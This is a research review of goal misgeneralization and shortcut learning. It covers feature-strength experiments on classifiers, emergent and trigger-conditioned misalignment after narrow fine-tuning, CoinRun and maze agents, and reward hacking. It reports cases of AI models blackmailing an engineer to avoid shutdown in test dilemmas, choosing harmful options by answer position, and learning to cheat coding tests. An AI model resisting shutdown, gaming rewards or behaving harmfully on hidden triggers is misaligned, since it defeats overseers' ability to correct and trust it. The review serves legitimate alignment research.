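Researchers can often change one cue in a text and leave the others alone, which is rarely possible with photographs. For example, the same explanation can be written in Spanish or English, and with a true or false claim. A 2026 study used this to compare 37 features of text by confounding them two at a time.

In the study's main example, the author trained a language model to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. Every passage in X was Spanish code and every passage in Y was English prose, so the model could tell them apart by either the language or the kind of text. The author then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted them by language.

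### A contest for every pair of features

Each feature has two values, such as formal or casual, confident or hedged, truthful or lying. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and passages with all four combinations of values could be written for 663 of them. The author trained on each of those 663 pairs twice, which makes 1,326 contests. For example, one contest trained on Spanish code against English prose, and another on English code against Spanish prose.

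A language model wrote most of the passages to specification, and another checked that each had the intended feature values. Both categories used the same pool of topics, so the label could not be inferred from the topic. A simple program added features such as leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, and compared two ways of turning it into a classifier. Fine-tuning trains all the model's weights further until it answers X or Y correctly. A linear probe leaves those weights unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the passage.

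### One number per feature

To score a contest between features A and B, the author took the two test combinations in which they point to different categories and measured how strongly the classifier favored A's answer. The measure is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A's answer, and its unit is the nat. The average over the two combinations is the difference D(A, B). The author's proposal is that every feature has a strength s such that

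D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Suppose the log-odds in favor of language are 3 nats for Spanish prose and 1 nat for English code. The difference of 2 nats corresponds to odds of e², or about 7 to 1, that the classifier relies on language. If the classifier favors code over lying by 3 nats, we can predict without testing language against lying that it should favor language by 5 nats, or about 150 to 1. Chess ratings work similarly, and the same kind of score can describe which objects an agent prefers to pursue.

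To test the proposal, the author fitted the strengths to all pairs except one and predicted the winner of the remaining pair. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The results were also transitive (when A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C) in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. The length, topic and layout of the passages predicted the winners barely better than chance.

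For probes, simple algebra explains much of this success. Suppose feature A moves a passage's average activations by a or −a from a common center, and feature B moves them by b or −b. The two training categories then lie at a + b and −(a + b), and a simple probe scores each passage by its projection onto a + b. A conflict passage at a − b gets the score

(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore follows the feature that moves the activations more. The margin is the difference between two squares, one for each feature, and the linear example with two weights depends on the same squares.

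No such derivation exists for fine-tuning, so its 92.4% is more informative. The two methods also rank the features differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. Fine-tuned models respond much more to small planted marks, such as a random string that occurs once in a passage, than one would expect from the marks' effect on the activations.

Because every feature predicts the training labels perfectly, a feature's strength is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. But strength depends on both the model and the training method, so a feature that is strong for a probe may be weak for fine-tuning.

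### Lying is a weak feature

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and harmfulness were among the weakest. One experiment tested lying against emotional tone. A test passage explained in a flat tone that underground clockwork engines cause the ocean tides. Although every sentence was false, the classifier put the passage in the unemotional category by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on data that confounded the two features would have detected emotional language instead.

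Making the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence an outrageous lie, moved fine-tuned models toward it by about 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of the near ties, but not the contests with a clear winner. The same change moved probes by only about 0.2 nats.

Fine-tuning four other models gave similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. In the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features were stronger under fine-tuning, and harmfulness gained the most.

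A single strength value per feature can't always predict which feature a model will learn. A model fine-tuned on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood. With confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence, even though each feature's strength was the same in both cases. This kind of reversal occurred for only a few pairs of features and almost never with probes, and the author found no conclusive explanation.

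When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, as the multi-view theory predicts. But in about 40% of the near-tie runs, the fine-tuned model learned neither feature and gave the same answer to almost every passage, an outcome the theory does not include.

### Naming the intended feature

If the intended feature is the weaker one, a designer can try naming it in the prompt. The author tested this with instructions such as to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, naming a feature made fine-tuned models rely on it more in the large majority of conditions, and usually even when they had been favoring a competing feature. With the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Models relied slightly less on some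 of the strongest features when the prompt named them, perhaps because their reliance was already near its maximum.

Naming barely affected probes that averaged activations over the passage. The instruction changes the model's answer but hardly changes its representation of the text, which is all these probes use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered the test in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

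The two results are compatible because the prompts serve different purposes. In the classification task, the prompt defines what the labels mean. In inoculation, the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so training puts little pressure on the weights to produce Spanish without it. Tan and colleagues propose this explanation, and it resembles gradient starvation, with the prompt as the cue that already accounts for the answer. Both methods require the designer to know about at least one of the confounded features.

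The feature-strength study also tried breaking the correlation with counterexamples labeled by the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. This is roughly what the compression account implies, since the number of counterexamples at its crossover changes much less than their share does. Adding a third combination, such as English code labeled as code, led to correct answers on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs. This method systematically failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

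### How reliable the feature-strength study is

The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An AI research system ran most of the experiments. The author checked them mainly by reading the system's reports and never reviewed the code in detail, though spot checks confirmed that the code reproduced the headline numbers.

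The author worries most about the generated passages, which also received only spot checks. Errors in them would matter most for subtle features. For example, lying would look like a weaker cue than it is if the passages meant to contain lies had only minor inaccuracies. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because lying still lost the contests that had been clearly decided even when the lies were outrageous. The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad finding that conspicuous properties of a text beat subtle ones.

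### Confounds that nobody planted

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that these datasets contain accidental correlations. If all the programming requests are in formal language, for example, a model may learn to answer formal language with code.

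Researchers built a program that searches for prompts on which a model applies an ordinary behavior in the wrong context. When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it can reply that this is incorrect and then give the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. The model can evidently compute the sum, so the form of the question seems to trigger the contradiction. Of 75 prompts the search produced to elicit unjustified contradictions, 52% succeeded with Haiku 4.5 and 9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program looks for failures, these figures don't measure how often users encounter them. But rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly, so the problem isn't limited to a few odd phrasings.

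Murray and colleagues traced several failures of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to particular patterns in that data and confirmed the cause by changing the data. Experiments with planted cues cannot show whether such confounds also arise by accident in the training of real assistants, and this work shows that they do.

### Why narrow bad advice has broad effects

The most widely studied confound in language models concerns how broadly a model should apply a behavior it was trained on. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and not tell the user it was insecure. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, a result called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extends the finding to other kinds of training data.

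In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 requests in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. Incorrect answers from every domain produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones.

A set of bad medical answers fits both a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a general one, "give harmful answers". The data contain only medical questions, so nothing in them favors the narrow rule, and models trained on these answers behave as if they had learned something closer to the general one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues showed the general solution is much easier to reach, as judged by its efficiency and stability.

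In neural network research, a solution's efficiency usually means how much it lowers the loss for a given size of change to the weights. Its stability usually means how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed slightly. Gradient descent would tend to find an efficient solution sooner, and the randomness of training would be less likely to dislodge a stable one. The large-margin solution in Morwani and colleagues' theorem reflects a similar preference.

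Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found no run that fit the training data at least as well as another run but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. This is consistent with training strongly favoring the general solution, but they varied only the learning-rate schedule and used one model and one dataset.

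Models learn a narrower rule when the training data include contrasting examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

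In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when the questions, which had nothing to do with programming, came with an instruction to format the answer like code. The harmless examples had thus narrowed the circumstances in which the model misbehaved, but its misbehavior still extended beyond code. Inoculation has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues brought the misbehavior back with prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning.

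Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a single general solution exists. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 model-dataset combinations. Rewriting the training examples in another format while keeping their content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

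The correlation comes from the layer where it was strongest. For the advice datasets, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data, and they leave more room for a malicious answer, so distance may not be the only cause. The effect of format is harder to explain away, and it matches the feature-strength study, in which conspicuous surface features were strong. A general solution may still be easier to learn than a narrow one, but these results suggest that a "general" solution covers a wide region around the training data rather than every situation.

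### Training that improves only the test

Good behavior learned in training can also fail to generalize. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action in three such tests.

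| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, the model refrains from harm | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, the model also explains its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

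Training on similar dilemmas lowered the rate in these tests but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The advice data lowered the rate by as much with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and the model trained on it also did best in an older version of the audits. In the advice examples the user faces the dilemma, so the model can't succeed just by recognizing a test scenario and avoiding the tempting action.

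The quality of the advice data mattered, as well as how much it differed from the test. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to better match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

This appears to conflict with emergent misalignment, where training on narrow data has broad effects. One possible reason is that Claude already refrained from harm in most of the dilemmas, so examples of it doing so left little for training to change. Bad medical advice, by contrast, is very unlike a well-trained assistant's usual answers. Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation is consistent with this, but no one has tested that explanation on Kutasov and colleagues' data.

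Training a model on data similar to a test makes the test less informative. A developer who sees the rate fall from 22% to 1% can't tell from the drop alone whether the model has learned to act ethically or to recognize this kind of dilemma.

### From labels to rewards

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, study goals more directly. Their models assign crews to trading voyages and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of rules that never mentions cost. They first trained each model on documents about dispatchers with one of these two motives, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same choice of crew.

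When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning data fit both motives, and the earlier documents determined which one each model followed. But replacing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with examples of the opposite motive reduced these rates to 13% and 46%. The charter model still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

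In a separate comparison with another model, Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, again using assignments that fit both motives. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents' effect on charter choices was 34% with fine-tuning but only 8% with reinforcement learning. When it did reason, it often recalled phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Most conditions had only one seed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

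Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Their rewards favored harmless behavior and so supported what the documents taught, whereas the rewards for assigning crews were equally compatible with pursuing profit. This difference in rewards may explain the different outcomes, although the models and documents also differed.

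The feature-strength study went beyond classification by training models to behave differently on the two categories, for instance cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When the two features in a pair were clearly unequal in strength, the behavior always depended on the same feature that models had relied on for labeling. Training on preferences between answers favored the same features in the pairs tested. The study did not test reinforcement learning, which it lists as future work along with agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions).

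The crew assignments don't fill this gap because each is a single decision. In a longer task, an agent's actions influence which examples it sees, so a ranking of features from fixed sets of labeled passages may not hold for it.

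## Case reports of goal misgeneralization

An agent in a game makes hundreds of decisions in a row, so its behavior gives more evidence of its goal than a single choice does. Most documented cases of goal misgeneralization come from such agents. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions to distinguish the pursuit of a wrong goal from other failures.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes through an environment. In the first, the path comes from an agent that pursues some goal, written as a reward function R. In the second, it comes from a device, a fixed rule d that links observations to actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so its probability is a weighted average:

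p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R),

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d),

where η is the weight that each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The same calculation shows which goal is most likely, because the probability of R after seeing the path is proportional to p(τ | R)·η(R).

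The researchers checked the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced paths that led efficiently to a fixed square after the real goal had moved, and 0.067 for paths that wandered randomly until they hit a memorized route. But the researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules, so the check doesn't show how the formula would classify a trained network. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the goals and that the sums become intractable in large environments. For their video games, they inferred the goals from behavior instead.

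Shah and colleagues (2022), who described the agent that follows its partner between spheres, define goal misgeneralization in a way that isn't limited to reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, makes it do the task well. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent only with some other goal.

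The main difference between the two definitions is Shah and colleagues' capability condition. Suppose the coin is on a ledge higher than the agent has learned to jump, and the agent runs to the right end. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent acts purposefully but gets no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the agent could not have reached the coin.

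Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and it sets no threshold for "a little tuning" or for doing a task "well". Several goals can also fit the same behavior. In one of their examples, an assistant learns from two of Alice's past bookings how much she values cost, stops and night flights. The weights (−1, −5, −3) and (1, −5, 2) both fit her choices, because she avoided a stop each time. The first set describes Alice correctly, but an assistant that learned the second would prefer expensive night flights.

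*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes a capability condition. The paper calls an environment ambiguous if training there doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, and proves that such training may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

### The coin, the wall and the direction

In CoinRun, the coin (the intended cue) and both possible proxies, the right-hand direction and the wall at the end of the level, were perfectly redundant in training, so neither proxy earned reward more often than the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn, which is plausible because the agent doesn't have to recognize any object. But they didn't measure this separately, and the agent's adoption of a cue doesn't by itself show that the cue was easier to learn.

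The agent's network has two outputs, and both were examined to find out which proxy the agent had learned. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, those estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

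The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed this estimate would have stayed there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. The reward depended on the coin, but the critic assigned high value to the wall and the actor moved right, even though the actor and critic share most of their network. Correcting the critic might therefore not be enough to correct the agent's behavior.

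When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000, so this result doesn't contradict the multi-view theory, in which a handful of exceptions can have no effect.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. Agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they seem to have hit it only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced their behavior.

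### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner, so the cheese and the corner were perfectly redundant cues. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at that corner, ranging from 1×1 to 16×16. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they continued to use location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

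This seems to conflict with the strong effect of a few random coins. The random coins could be anywhere, whereas the cheese was always toward the upper right. An agent could head for that region and look for the cheese only once it got close. A similar rule works almost everywhere in CoinRun, because an agent that moves right comes near the coin wherever it is. In a maze, the path to the corner may never come near the cheese. This could explain why a small range of positions was enough for the coin but not for the cheese, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

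*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a 5×5 cheese region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. So this agent had not simply learned to ignore the cheese.

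Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict this even when Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps to it. This suggests that cheese that looked close attracted the agent even when the route was long.

About halfway through the network, one layer produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high values follow the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the route mainly, but not only,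 through the position of the cheese.

Raising one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in other ways.

The network therefore represented the intended cue, which partly controlled its behavior. This resembles the image classifiers whose last layer did not use a cue that earlier layers still represented. However, locating the cheese was useful in training because its position varied within the 5×5 region. The networks trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the corner, and Mini and colleagues didn't look for cheese channels in them. It is still unknown whether a network trained with perfectly redundant cues represents the cheese at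 all.

### Color, shape and too many keys

Agents can also learn proxies other than position. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, so color and shape predicted the reward equally well. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

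This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but correct behavior if they wanted yellow objects. Color may have been easier for the network to extract, but this experiment doesn't measure that. Later researchers re-examined the case with many more agents.

In the last game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key, so the proxy, collecting keys, was a necessary step toward the goal. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys never earned reward, but Langosco and colleagues point out that collecting them gives an agent more frequent successes than opening chests does.

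It is less clear that this agent meets either definition. If it opens every chest in the end, it loses only time. The discount factor in training was 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour reduces the value of the remaining chests by about 10%, which hardly leaves a "low" reward. Sometimes the agent did much worse and spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. But mistaking a display for real keys looks like a failure of perception as much as a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which studies how the choice of training levels can prevent such failures, also found the proxy goal hard to define here and instead counted the keys the agent carried.

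### Five further examples

Shah and colleagues designed three of their examples to produce the failure and found two in systems that others had built.

| Example | Origin | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Relation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters | Designed | Collect apples, and shields only while monsters are present | Collect shields even without monsters | Not fully redundant; shields were useful most of the time |
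| Trees | Designed | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Nearly redundant at first; faster chopping brought more immediate reward |
| Arithmetic | Designed | Ask only for unknown values | Ask at least one question | Perfectly redundant |
| Following a partner | Found | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Redundant while the partner was present; easier than exploring |
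| InstructGPT | Found, doubtful | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative even when this is harmful | Unclear, because the feedback may have been wrong |

In the first example, agents gain a point for each apple and lose one for each unshielded collision with a monster. Agents trained on rounds of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In rounds of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. The agents caused the distribution shift themselves by destroying the monsters. Agents trained on rounds of 100 steps experienced the period after the monsters were gone during training, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

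The tree agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29% when nine trees are left, 9% when one is left and one in a million when none are. While the agent was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. By the time getting better no longer always increased its reward, the agent was skilled enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the environment. It eventually learned to chop sustainably, but it could never recover in a version where trees can't grow back once all are gone.

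One could equally say that this agent had not yet learned the consequences of its actions. It corrected its behavior once it had the relevant experience, unlike the CoinRun agents, whose training had ended. The example is more useful for showing that a temporary error can do permanent damage.

In the arithmetic example, Shah and colleagues did not change the model's weights. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues, each showing how to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns appropriately, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The rule "ask exactly two questions" also fit every sample, but Gopher did not follow it, so the samples alone can't explain which of the compatible rules it followed.

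The agent that follows its partner is the most convincing example from an existing system. Its developers never rewarded it for following, but they also trained it to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner a more available cue. The partner sometimes disappeared during training, so the agent also had to remember the order. The agent came from another project, but the researchers had to build the partner that revealed the problem by following the wrong order.

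InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If people had rewarded it only for answering harmless questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fit their feedback. However, its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. One developer guessed that the ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, so *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, leaves open whether this was goal misgeneralization and uses the case to show how hard that is to identify.

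### Language models trained on correct rewards

Few reports about language models qualify as goal misgeneralization, as InstructGPT illustrates. Language models' rewards often come from human judgments or imperfect automatic tests, and a model that exploits an error in these is gaming its specification rather than misgeneralizing a goal. Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because each answer is known.

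Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice problems. The correct answer was always option A, so the right number and the first position predicted reward equally well. On 135 new problems with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly did not develop this bias.

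Some of the models could still solve the problems. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then chose A. A second language model judged that this kind of mismatch occurred in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a stricter check of the final number found it in 19%. Even the lower figure is good evidence that the models kept some of their ability to solve the problems, because the correct calculation and the wrong choice appear in the same answer.

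The preference for A also affected the model's answer when asked whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps on shuffled mathematics problems, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when that option came first. This is only one question, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

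The first stage of training may have strengthened the effect, because the models had to give a letter without reasoning, which makes solving the problem much harder but choosing A no harder. Mishra and colleagues also rewarded only the format and the final letter, so the reward didn't depend on whether the choice agreed with the reasoning. Each problem is a single exchange, so the result doesn't show that an agent would pursue a wrong goal over a long task.

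Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) report a borderline case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on examples of two characters. One answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, and the other does the reverse. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labeled B. The case is borderline because, although the rewards were correct, the earlier fine-tuning had taught the refusals directly, so some of the feedback was incorrect.

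Their mathematical model is still useful, because it describes how reinforcement learning chooses between behaviors that earn equal reward. Suppose a model uses behavior i with probability wᵢ, and training adjusts only these probabilities. Let rᵢ be the average reward of behavior i and r̄ the model's overall average. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, then the score of behavior i changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). For two behaviors with the same maximum reward r*,

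d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄).

The behavior that starts out more common therefore increases its lead over the other as long as some behaviors earn less than the maximum. Suppose the intended behavior starts at 20%, the proxy at 30% and a useless behavior at 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. By the time the useless behavior has fallen to 1%, the proxy is at 82% and the intended behavior at 17%. As in the multi-view theory, a modest initial advantage becomes a large one, even though both behaviors earn the same reward. The calculation assumes that the behaviors themselves stay fixed, but they may change when a real network is trained.

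*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout) reports that training on correctly labeled outcomes can make a model more likely to cheat on coding tasks. Although the outcomes in the training data were correct, 32% of the reasoning texts stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Since the model also learned to imitate this reasoning, the case meets the condition of correct feedback only if one judges the feedback by outcomes alone.

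The reward itself is another possible proxy. A model that seeks high reward behaves as intended whenever the reward is correct, so this goal is consistent with even perfect feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether models seek reward. But incorrect rewards may have taught a model to seek reward, so finding this tendency is not enough to classify it as goal misgeneralization.

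### Is "goal" the right word?

A skeptic could call all of these cases ordinary shortcut failures and consider the talk of goals unnecessary. Shah and colleagues' definition makes this objection harder to dismiss because it also covers image classifiers. They include a network that labels any picture with snow as a wolf, and describe its goal as detecting snow. On that reading, almost any classifier that consistently relies on a proxy has a wrong goal, and the term adds little to what was already known about shortcuts.

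Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reply that wrong goals and missing capabilities call for different remedies. They consider an agent that has learned both to predict the outcomes of its actions and to estimate how good each outcome is. If the predictions are poor, improving them makes the agent behave better. But if the agent overvalues keys, better predictions only make it more efficient at collecting them.

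This argument is convincing for agents built that way, but the CoinRun agent is a single network that turns images into actions, and the experiments don't show that it predicts where its actions will lead. A rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" could produce the same behavior. Ngo and colleagues reserve the term "internally-represented goal" for systems that choose actions by predicting whether they lead to favored outcomes, and consider it an open question how far networks of this kind do so. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network has learned to search for ways to achieve its own objective.

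The maze network provides some evidence that goals and skills are separate. Changing one number sent it to a different place while it continued to navigate competently, so part of the network seems to specify a target that other parts use. The network could work this way without planning, and it may have more than one goal. Describing its goal as "reach the corner" would have been wrong in most of the mazes where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions.

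The word "goal" is therefore useful to the extent that a proposed goal predicts behavior in new situations. "Reach the wall" and "move right" predicted different behavior at the permeable wall, and only "move right" predicted it correctly. For the agent among the spheres, "follow the partner" summarizes many different movements around obstacles that no fixed sequence of actions would explain. For a model that always answers A, saying that its goal is to choose A adds no predictions to saying that it has a habit of choosing A.

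## Controlled studies of agents: seeds, training history and choice of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, but it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggested that it had learned to pursue a color regardless of shape. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents, most of them in a simpler maze. They found that much of the apparent preference for color came from the way computers store images, and that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

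### Agents that differ only in their seeds

The original game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the original trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors. They used only 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, so an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train sets of 100 agents that differed only in their seeds.

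The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent needed to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for random movement. To measure preference, they recorded how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object in about 20% of levels, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference.

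The first 100 agents were trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the green line, while others still went to the gem. A simple preference for color can't explain this shift, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

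The image format explains this. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on the red channel, it barely detects a green line and goes to the yellow gem.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a red line is invisible in the green channel and a green line is invisible in the red one. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. The results for red and green lines against the yellow gem were also much more alike than with textures. The textures contain more of some colors than others, which probably made the yellow line easier to see in one channel.

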